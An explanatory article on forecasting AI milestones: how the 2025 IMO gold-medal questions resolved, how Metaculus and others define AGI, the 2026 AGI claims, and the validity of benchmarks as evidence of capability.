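OpenAI made its announcement after the closing ceremony but before the closing party. In *IMO 2025* (2025), a volunteer grader at the contest was disappointed that the students had less than an hour of attention after receiving their medals. A coordinator for problem 6 reportedly said that the jury and coordinators generally found the timing "rude and inappropriate".

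*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (Mowshowitz, 2025) collects differing accounts of how long the IMO asked AI companies to wait before announcing their results. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that an IMO board member had asked the company to wait until after the ceremony, and that OpenAI had done so. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said that the board had originally asked all AI labs to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received the recognition they deserved. Mikhail Samin, a critic of OpenAI, reported that the companies cooperating with the IMO had met its representatives on 16 July and agreed to announce nothing before 28 July. Harmonic, a smaller company, waited until then, while DeepMind got permission to announce earlier.

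These accounts could all be true, since OpenAI was not one of the cooperating companies. Brown said that about two months earlier the IMO had invited OpenAI to take part in a formal, Lean-based event, and that OpenAI had declined because it was working on ordinary-language proofs. The date of the announcement did not affect the forecasting questions, but OpenAI's decision to work separately affected the evidence, because the IMO had no part in grading its proofs. The rush may also have made other companies' grading worse. The volunteer grader describes employees of another AI company arriving at the celebration dinner with laptops and asking graders to mark their model's solutions on the spot.

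Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed DeepMind's 35 points and praised its solutions. But in a statement quoted in The Sizzle's *World student math competition disses OpenAI over AI claims* (2025), he said the IMO could not validate the methods behind the AI results. It did not know how much computing the companies had used, whether people had been involved or whether anyone could reproduce the results. Any competent mathematician can check a published proof, but nobody outside the company can tell from it whether the system wrote it in four and a half hours or how many other proofs the system discarded.

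The mathematician Terence Tao objected to comparisons between AI systems and contestants for much the same reason. He asked readers to imagine a team leader who gives the students several days per problem, rewrites the questions in a more convenient form, or lets them use textbooks and the internet. The six students might work together on each problem, with the leader steering them away from dead ends and submitting only their best solution. If no solution was good enough, the team could withdraw without anyone knowing it had taken part. Students who might not reliably win bronze under normal conditions could reliably win gold under some of these. Tao said that he would not comment on self-reported results if the developer hadn't disclosed its method before the contest, and that he was not criticising any particular result.

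If OpenAI's account is accurate, several of these changes do not apply, since its model had no internet access, worked from the official wording and kept to the time limit. But the company did not say how many solutions the model had tried in parallel. Christiano's rules allowed a system to try several solutions in parallel and choose the best automatically, so Tao's point about selection is no objection to the bet's outcome. Silent withdrawals do not affect the outcome either, because the bet was on whether any company would succeed. Hidden failures would matter a lot, though, to someone who wanted to know how reliable such systems are.

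Mowshowitz replied that Tao's concerns were valid but mattered mainly for comparing one model with another. He argued that almost any high-school student would still score zero with most of the advantages on Tao's list. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the conditions account for the result, but it doesn't show that the systems were as good as a student who scored 35 under normal exam conditions.

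People also disagreed about the word "official". Hassabis said that IMO coordinators and experts had "officially graded and certified" DeepMind's results. The volunteer grader called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because asking a couple of coordinators to check some solutions is very different from putting them through the contest's full process. Chen (2025), in *IMO 2024 and 2025*, explains that the organisers write a marking scheme for each problem before the exam, and that both the coordinators and each country's team leader then go through the students' solutions. Coordinators also confer to keep their marks consistent. The marking schemes are not public. In a June discussion in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), Joseph Myers had said that any developer wanting properly comparable marks should already be making arrangements with the organisers.

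The grader's complaint did not name DeepMind. Dolinar's confirmation suggests that the grading of DeepMind's proofs was more than a favour from a couple of coordinators, but it doesn't establish that the proofs went through the same process as the students'. This uncertainty didn't matter for Christiano's purposes, because he had said he would accept even a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

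### How the questions resolved

The main Manifold market stood at about 40% shortly before OpenAI's announcement and jumped to 93% after it. Christiano then confirmed the result, and the market resolved yes. The IMO part of a more loosely worded question, Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad*, also resolved yes. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* had stricter terms. It gave developers a month to report their results, so that models trained on the published solutions would have little chance to qualify. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved no.

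| Question | What had to happen | Source or resolver | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's rules for the bet | An AI built before the 2025 contest fully solves enough problems for gold within the time limits | Christiano, relying on credible public announcements | Yes |
| Manifold, main market | An AI gets gold by the end of 2025 | Acknowledgement by Christiano or Yudkowsky | Yes |
| Manifold, cash version | Same wording | Manifold's staff | Annulled in December 2024 |
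| Manifold, 2025 contest only | Gold-level score reported by 20 August, with students' time limits and no internet | Reports in reliable publications | The companies' reported results met the terms |
| Manifold, several Olympiads | An AI wins gold before the end of 2025 | The market's creator | Yes for the IMO |
| Manifold, public AI | A model that outsiders could use before the contest produces gold-level solutions | The market's creator, citing the testing site MathArena | No |
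| Polymarket | Any AI gets gold by the end of 2025 | The IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize | No, judging by the final prices |

The annulled market was a real-money version of the main one. Manifold closed it seven months before the contest, explaining on its site that the resolution criteria were "not really good enough" for a cash market and that it had created the cash version "in haste". Manifold apparently considered the same criteria good enough for play money, and they caused little trouble there in the end. But it couldn't have known that in 2024, when Christiano and Yudkowsky might still have disagreed about the outcome.

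The dispute over publicly accessible AI was about how much help a model may have. MathArena had tested publicly available models on the 2025 problems, and none came close to gold. A trader cited researchers who had obtained solutions to five problems from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that anyone could use. The market's creator rejected this because the researchers had given the model hints and sampled many solutions. For problem 1, for example, they suggested a proof by induction. People who already know a solution can unintentionally nudge a model towards it, and the creator pointed out that a prompt containing all six solutions would produce a perfect score.

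The creator then promised that if someone found a prompting strategy that got gold from one of these models on the 2025 problems, and exactly the same strategy got gold or nearly so on the 2026 problems, everyone who had bet on yes would receive twice what they would have won. Nobody could have tailored the strategy to the 2026 problems in advance, so the test would fairly separate real ability from hints.

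Polymarket's question looked like the main Manifold market but resolved differently. It asked whether "any AI" would get an IMO gold medal by the end of 2025, and would resolve yes if either of two sources, the Grand Challenge or the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize, showed that an AI had won its challenge or prize. The Grand Challenge required open-source release before the contest, and the AIMO Prize is also for openly shared models. OpenAI's and DeepMind's systems were unreleased experimental models, so they could not win either.

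Trading on this market totaled about $1 million. In the last trades listed on Struct, a site that lists Polymarket trades, "no" sold for 99.9 cents and "yes" for 0.1 cents, so the market almost certainly settled "no". Someone who bet "yes" because they correctly predicted that an AI would solve five problems under contest conditions would have lost their whole stake.

The difference was visible in the prices before the contest. One trader on Manifold noticed that the chance of an AI gold was about 30% on real-money markets and 70% on Manifold. Another guessed that the real-money questions were about open-source AI. The rules for Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* referred to "an AI" winning gold and didn't mention open source, but Kalshi relied on the Grand Challenge's committee and XTX Markets to verify the outcome. A good part of the gap probably came from which resolution sources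 were named, though anyone who compared only the headlines would have thought that the two groups of traders disagreed about AI's mathematical ability.

Metaculus put the restriction in the title of its question, *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), so forecasters can see that an unreleased system won't count. Polymarket, by contrast, reused the same wording and the same two sources in Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*. In one set of trades there, "yes" cost 82 cents. Those traders may have expected an open model to win, or they may not have read the part of the question that lists the sources.

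### How much the gold medals showed

Christiano lost the bet on gold but was right about the hardest problem of 2025, Problem 6, which neither system solved. He had said in 2022 that a gold medal without the hardest problem would change his views less. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) goes further, arguing that the medals provided very little evidence about whether AI had gained new mathematical abilities.

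The argument starts from difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. On Chen's scale, a problem rated 5 is easy by IMO standards and one rated 50 is "brutal":

| Problem | Field | Rating | Solved by both systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Yes |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Yes |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Yes |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Yes |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Yes |
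| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | No |

An IMO normally has two easy problems, two medium ones and two hard ones. In 2025 five of the six were rated 25 or lower for difficulty, which had happened only once before since 2000. AI systems had already solved harder problems than those five. In May, DeepMind's Deep Think had solved one rated 30 from the US national contest, and in 2024 AlphaProof, one of DeepMind's specialised systems, had solved an IMO problem rated 40. The remaining 2025 problem was harder than any an AI had solved. The results therefore showed only that the new systems' ability lay between medium and extremely hard problems, which most people following the subject could have said beforehand.

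Epoch AI also examined the solutions. The systems solved problem 3, which asks about functions that satisfy a certain divisibility rule, with the obvious approach of trying different values, especially prime numbers. In problem 1, a person can see that one of the lines must run along a side of a triangle, and that removing it leaves a smaller version of the same problem. The systems reached the same conclusion through paragraphs of algebra. Problem 6 needed more originality, and no language model found the right answer.

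Chen's ratings are subjective, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and they measure difficulty for people. Problem 1 was the easiest for humans, but none of the publicly available models that MathArena tested could solve it. The experimental systems did solve it, which looks like some kind of progress. Epoch AI guesses that they simply needed more thinking time to work around their poor spatial intuition.

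Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025) gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, mostly because the problems might be easy, and warned that such a medal would attract headlines without showing much. It gave only a 5% chance that a language model would solve problem 3 or 6, or produce a qualitatively creative solution. Two language models then solved problem 3. But over 15% of the students solved it too, a higher share than for any problem 3 in the previous ten years, so solving problem 3 was another threshold that was lower than it looked. The forecaster, Greg Burnham, still conceded that he hadn't expected language models to get this good at proofs so soon.

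Epoch AI grants that the systems had become more reliable. They could submit only one solution to each problem, and for five of the six problems it was a complete proof. Software cannot verify a proof written in ordinary language, though mathematicians have well-developed standards for judging one. The result therefore suggested that language models could learn to meet experts' standards in work that is hard to check automatically, at least when the reasoning is not too difficult.

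## Questions that try to define artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that can do most of the thinking that people can. Unlike an Olympiad gold medal, it has no marking scheme or date, so anyone who writes a forecasting question about it has to invent a test. The two best-known attempts are Metaculus questions from 2020, each combining four tests. Both were still open in late October 2026, seven weeks after OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive said that AGI was here.

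### The "weak" question

About 1,800 people have forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the criteria, all of which a typical college-educated person should be able to meet easily. A single AI system has to:

- hold up reliably in a Turing test as demanding as the one for the Loebner Prize's silver medal
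- score at least 90% on Winogrande or a comparable set of Winograd sentences
- match the 75th percentile of students (a score of 600 in 2016) on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the 1980s video game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and controls alone, exploring all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

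The system must also be "unified" enough to explain its answer to an SAT problem or describe what it is doing in the game. This stops a developer from passing with four specialised programs joined together. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), passing would be easier than fully matching human intelligence, but succeeding in such different areas would take some impressive general intelligence.

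In a Turing test, judges hold typed conversations and try to tell the computer from a person. The Loebner Prize, a yearly contest of this kind that last ran in 2019, offered a silver medal for a program that judges could not tell from a human. Nobody ever won the medal. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that passing such a test is the hardest of the four criteria, because it is the only one with an opponent trying to make the system fail. In 2025, researchers in San Diego found that judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of five-minute conversations. It is unclear whether five minutes is long enough to count. Developers have little reason to organise a tougher test, since they generally want their assistants to admit to being AI.

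Winograd sentences test common sense. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", a reader needs to know something about trophies and suitcases to tell what "it" refers to. OpenAI reported 87.5% on Winogrande for GPT-4 in 2023. At least one later model could probably reach 90%, but developers have largely moved on to harder tests.

Metaculus's SAT criterion was meant to show that a system can read diagrams and solve problems without training on hundreds of past papers. GPT-4 scored 700 in 2023, and AI now solves research-level mathematics problems, so the remaining doubt is whether a model can meet the limit on training data. A commenter on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet that every current language model had SAT questions somewhere in its training data, and that no developer would remove them just to satisfy Metaculus. That seems right,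 so a model could get a perfect score and still fail the criterion as written.

Montezuma's Revenge tests whether a system can explore and learn quickly when rewards are rare. The closest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the harness. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that it also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. A system that learns new games this efficiently might well manage Montezuma's Revenge, though the Atari game also requires well-timed jumps. No developer seems to have published an attempt under the question's conditions. A current model's training data also presumably includes descriptions of the game's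 rooms, and the criteria don't specify whether such a model would still be learning from "just visual inputs".

Current systems can probably meet at least two of the criteria in spirit, and perhaps all four, but nobody has tested a single system on all four. Such a test isn't strictly necessary, because the question can also resolve on a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system meets the criteria. If people dispute the claim, the question's author chooses two AI experts, and the three of them vote on it. The resolution date is then the day someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if the vote comes much later.

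### The stronger question

In Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), the tests need only be within reach of "at least some humans". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the question for play-money traders, gives these four:

- a two-hour Turing test in which participants can send text, images and audio, and judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the computer
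- assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people
- at least 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from law to virology
- at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, with only one attempt at each

Because the test lasts two hours and uses three media, it is hard for a system to pass with stock replies. One success is enough to resolve the question if Metaculus' administrators think the test was well designed. But someone has to recruit the judges and human contestants, and nobody seems to have publicly tested a current model in this format.

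The model car is there because the other tests involve no physical work. Of the eight criteria in the two questions, it is probably the furthest from what current systems can do. A robotics company with a suitable machine would also have more obvious ways to show what it can do than building a model Ferrari, although the rules allow a "sufficiently similar" demonstration.

MMLU was meant to show broad knowledge, and leading models passed 90% on average in 2024. The 75% minimum was harder to check because developers usually publish only the average. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* records the criteria as they stood in March 2026, when only the 90% average remained. One plausible reason for dropping the minimum is that some subjects, notably virology, contain so many faulty questions that a perfect expert could score below it. The change was sensible, but it means that people who forecast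 in 2021 and 2026 were answering slightly different questions.

APPS measures whether a system can write a working program on the first try. Current models would probably do well on it, but developers now report results on harder tests. OpenAI, for example, published a score of 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 for Astra. Developers have little reason to run a 2021 benchmark on which a high score is no longer impressive. This is a particular problem for questions that combine several tests, because one missing result can hold up the whole resolution.

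### Why the forecasts moved

In February 2021, the median forecast for the weak question was 2036. By early 2025 it was 2026. Then it moved later for over a year while AI systems kept improving, and in the second half of 2026 it moved sharply earlier:

| Date | Median, weak question | Median, stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 2026 | April 2030 |
| September 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| Mid-October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 |
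| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Late October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

One explanation for the long drift is that forecasters are partly predicting whether anyone will run the tests, as they would have had to with the Othello question. Those who expect nobody to run them will give a later date.

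But a simpler explanation accounts for the weak question's drift. When a deadline passes without an event, forecasters have to move the probability they had put on earlier dates. In September 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance of a qualifying system by 10 January 2026, 50% by 16 April 2027 and 75% by 19 May 2030. Drawing straight lines between those points puts about 34% of the probability before 20 June 2026. Suppose forecasters learned nothing by then except that no system had qualified. They would strike out the 34%, leaving 66%, and the new median would be the date by which half of the remainder had been used up:

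0.34 + 0.66 ÷ 2 = 0.67

In the original forecast, the 67% mark falls around May 2029. Straight-line interpolation probably makes this date a little too late, but the actual median in June 2026 was earlier, at 23 June 2028. The passing of time could therefore explain the whole delay and more, even if forecasters had not become more pessimistic about AI or about whether anyone would run the tests.

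The same reasoning doesn't work for the stronger question. In early 2025, forecasters gave only a 25% chance of a system before October 2026, so perhaps 10 percentage points covered dates that had passed by October 2025. Removing those would have moved the median from 2030 to late 2031 at most, but it moved to 2033, so forecasters had changed their minds. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* discusses a wider shift in expectations that year, and its reading list includes reactions to GPT-5 and arguments that AI cannot yet keep learning on the job as people do.

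Within about four months of Metaculus' June figures, the weak question's median moved nine months earlier and the stronger question's moved more than two years earlier. The passage of time can't explain this reversal, because it can't make a median earlier. The two questions have different tests, so greater optimism about Montezuma's Revenge would not make forecasters expect the model car test to be passed sooner, whereas good news about AI in general would affect both medians. Astra's release was such news. It might also have made forecasters expect a developer to claim success soon, which would resolve either question without a public test, so the explanation based on testing remains possible.

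It better explains why the weak forecast was so late to begin with. In late October, Metaculus forecasters still gave a 25% chance that no qualifying system would appear before November 2029. They were more likely worried about the wording, the Turing test or whether anyone would run the tests, since it is hard to believe they doubted that AI could score 600 on the SAT by then.

The same forecast also gave a 25% chance to dates before 23 September 2026, even though that day had already passed. Some forecasters may not have updated. Others may have thought that a system already on the market, such as Astra, met the criteria and that a later ruling would use its launch date. Still others may be forecasting "AGI" by their own definition without checking the criteria, and the median combines all these forecasts.

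### Other definitions and the dates they give

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about a much more demanding kind of AGI. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks. The system can cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The baseline is human performance in 2025, so later improvements that workers make with AI tools don't raise the threshold.

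The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The experts' median date for that agreement was 2050, assuming it happens this century. The chance of agreement by 2050 is therefore closer to 40% (0.8 × 0.5) than to 50%. Without that assumption, the median date would be around 2057, when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8), interpolating between the experts' 50% date of 2050 and their 75% date of 2065. Multiplying medians like this is only approximate, but "AGI by 2050" can easily overstate the panel's forecast.

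LEAP's definition relies on a panel's vote rather than a test of any system. This avoids the trouble with Metaculus' criteria, but it means forecasters are predicting other people's opinions, which is easy to confuse with predicting the event itself. Comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute revised its report after a reader pointed out an error of this kind in the write-up of an earlier LEAP question. The word "every" also lets one obscure occupation delay agreement, as the threshold of 100% of jobs does.

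Other forecasters expect AGI much sooner and use a less demanding definition, or give none. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses "minimal AGI" for an AI that can do the sorts of cognitive tasks people can typically do. He has for many years put the chance of AGI by 2028 at about 50%. One forecast in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gives no definition and reads, in full, "AGI 2027."

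Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), asks how anyone will grade that prediction a year from now. The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018 and counted 33 as hits. Its stated practice is to judge a prediction with several conditions on all of them, not just the easiest. A prediction that doesn't define its terms has no clear conditions to check. The report may grade it "partial", as it did for a prediction that AI agents would make a "meaningful" scientific discovery, when people disagreed about whether the discoveries mattered.

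Different people made the 2027 and 2050 forecasts, so the gap between them cannot be put down to definitions alone. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. On LEAP's AGI question, however, the superforecasters' median was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. The two groups are therefore close together when they answer the same question, and the much larger gap to Legg's forecast comes from some mixture of a less demanding definition and a more optimistic forecaster. Separating the two would require Legg and LEAP's forecasters to answer using the same definition.

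### AGI as a term in a contract

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows a clause that for several years meant Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is too imprecise for a contract between two large companies with a lot of money at stake.

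In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. This is easier to check than the definition in OpenAI's charter, but it measures potential profit rather than generality. A company might make $100 billion from a very good advertising system, while a general system might earn much less because a competitor sold a similar one cheaply.

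In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. According to OpenAI, it would also keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from declaring AGI, which is a good reason to have someone else verify the claim.

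The clause no longer seems to apply. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence now runs through 2032. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor a panel, and Willison concludes that the clause has ended. OpenAI apparently never made a declaration for the panel to check.

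### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, a little over four months later. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a press briefing at which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He was more direct in an interview, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

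Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote "AGI has arrived" on X on 6 September, without hedging or giving a definition. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reported that he had made a similar claim in March. His definition then was modest. According to R&D World, it was an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars, and Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

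The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI that year and sold it the chips that trained Astra. Huang's word adds little evidence because he has a financial interest in the claim, though it could still be true. ARC Prize, which had measured Astra's most striking scores, said it was not claiming AGI.

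Neither man's statement meets the terms of the Metaculus questions. Huang did not develop Astra. Brockman helped lead the company that did, but he said that AGI had arrived, not that Astra could pass a Loebner-type Turing test or assemble a model Ferrari. Even a question about whether OpenAI had claimed to have built AGI would be awkward to resolve. Metaculus once asked whether OpenAI would claim within 30 days of releasing GPT-5 that the model was AGI, and the answer was clearly no. The answer to the same question about Astra would depend on whether the personal opinion of Brockman, OpenAI's president, counts as a claim by the company when its official launch posts did not repeat it.

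The AGI Society, a research association, responded on 10 September by assessing Astra against tests that researchers have proposed over the decades, from Turing's imitation game to the "coffee test", in which a machine must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. The society found strong results in several areas but concluded that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI", and that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions. The evidence for the imitation game came from earlier GPT models.

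Its comparison also shows why Metaculus requires a unified system. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra had only formalised and checked it. OpenAI's systems together could do something that no one has shown Astra can do alone.

### A bet on ten tasks

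The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours, complaining of "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus already had a definition of sorts in a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. In December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, listed ten tasks and agreed that doing eight of them would be strong evidence of generality:

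1. Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists, and summarise it accurately
2. Do much the same with new novels
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without making things up
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert
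7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same terms
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same terms
10. Turn mathematical proofs from the literature into a form that a computer can check

If AI can do eight of the tasks in their bet by the end of 2027, Gary Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Miles Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At these odds, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even (20 ÷ 22). In early 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

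The bet handles untested abilities better than the Metaculus questions do. A task counts even if no system has tried it, as long as it is technically feasible at modest cost, say $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Marcus and Brundage also excluded physical tasks, so that the result would not depend on unpredictable advances in hardware. But they leave much to a panel of judges with "broad discretion", who may take months and consult anyone they like.

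An AI system that did everything except the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks would score seven, one short of the threshold, and Brundage would lose. He therefore needs AI to reach the top of at least one field where very few people do, which is a strange requirement for general intelligence. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* argues that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. Marcus could fairly reply that Brundage accepted the list, and that the bet is about strong evidence for AGI, not its minimum requirements.

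At the end of 2025, Marcus judged in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that no system had solved more than four of the tasks, and perhaps none. Some of the tasks look different now. Computer-checked proofs have become common, and the judges might have to decide whether an AI solution to a great mathematical problem is a "Nobel-caliber" discovery, although mathematics has no Nobel Prize.

### Several tests, one hard test or no AGI question

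The argument for combining tests is that a developer can tune a system for any one of them. Training for the SAT won't help much with a video game, so a system that passes both without special preparation for either can probably do other things as well. This is a good argument, but a composite question resolves only when the last test is done. Suppose a system could pass all four tests, and each test independently has a 90% chance of being run properly within a year. The chance that all four are run is only 66% (0.9⁴). Requiring eight passes out of ten, or counting feasibility as Marcus and Brundage do, makes the result depend less on any one test being run.

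*How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) proposes a single, harder examination called the Turing-AGI Test. A judge designs several days of work for someone at a computer with internet access, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls. The AI passes if it does the job as well as a skilled person. Because the judge chooses the work, developers can't prepare for it as they could for a published set of questions. But one job is a small sample of everything people do, and a lenient judge could pick an easy one. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher quoted in ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, thinks the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test. Repeating the examination with many judges and occupations would help, but it would turn the examination into another composite.

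A third option is to stop asking about AGI. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) explains that LEAP set out to replace vague claims about AGI with questions such as when self-driving cars will provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips. Someone planning for unemployment or electricity demand would learn more from such questions than from a date for AGI, and resolvers could look up a number. However, separate forecasts do not show how likely one system is to do everything they cover. LEAP returned to AGI in its eighth survey.

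Question writers could keep the composite question and also ask about each part, to show whether a late date reflects doubts about conversation, robots or paperwork. Metaculus has done some of this, but the parts have attracted far fewer forecasters. By August 2025, around 1,700 people had forecast the arrival of weak AGI, compared with 90 for Metaculus' *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions* (2020), which covers MMLU, and 61 for Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021).

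## From a benchmark score to a capability: where the inference can fail

A score of 90% on MMLU is enough to resolve one part of Metaculus' stronger AGI question, but the model may still lack the broad knowledge that the test is meant to measure. Psychologists have faced the same problem for decades, because nobody can observe intelligence or personality directly. They say a test has construct validity to the degree that it measures what its makers say it measures.

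Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, list several kinds of evidence for construct validity. Four of them matter most for AI milestones:

- **Content validity:** the tasks cover all the important aspects of the ability. A test of office work that contained only spreadsheet tasks would lack it.
- **Convergent validity:** the results agree with other tests of the same ability. Two good mathematics tests should rank AI models in much the same order.
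- **Discriminant validity:** the results don't agree too closely with tests of something else. If a mathematics test demands answers in a strict computer format, weak models may fail because of the format.
- **Criterion validity:** the results agree with an outcome outside the test that people care about. Models that score well on a coding test should also write code that working programmers accept.

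Someone who concludes from a high score that a model has an ability is making four assumptions:

1. The scoring is correct.
2. The answers were not in the model's training data.
3. The tasks represent the ability named.
4. The ability carries over to real work.

A forecasting question about the score can resolve correctly even if all four are false, because the resolver only has to read the score.

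### How carefully researchers build benchmarks

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published up to 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189. An OpenAI model discarded off-topic papers and people checked the rest, which left 445 papers that each introduced a benchmark for language models. Then 29 experts answered the same list of questions about each paper.

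| What the experts looked for | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of the ability | 78.2% |
| Any evidence that the test is valid | 53.4% |
| A comparison with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| A comparison with human performance | 32.4% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

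Definitions often didn't help much, since 47.8% of them were of contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Researchers chose tasks from whatever data was easy to get, for all the tasks in 12.3% of the benchmarks and some of the tasks in another 27%. Nearly every paper had at least one weakness.

The review ends with eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define the ability they want to test, measure only that ability, choose representative tasks, admit the weaknesses of any data they reuse, prepare for contamination, use statistics to compare models, study the errors that models make, and justify the claim that the test is valid. Bean and colleagues apply the list to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems that its makers offered as a test of "informal reasoning". They judge it a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics. It is weaker evidence of general logical reasoning,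 because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

These percentages are approximate. When two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and its coverage ends before many of the tests that forecasters now bet on. FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam may be better or worse than the average conference benchmark. Epoch AI has started reviewing benchmarks one at a time. Of the eight benchmarks covered by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI rated one "Verified" and three "Flawed", and could not find enough information to judge the other four.

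### Wrong answer keys and unreliable graders

Humanity's Last Exam, the subject of Good Judgment Open's question, has a fair number of wrong official answers. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory, checked the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions against the scientific literature. It estimated that published evidence directly contradicted about 29% of the official answers. The exam's organisers then had experts review a similar set of questions, and the experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers.

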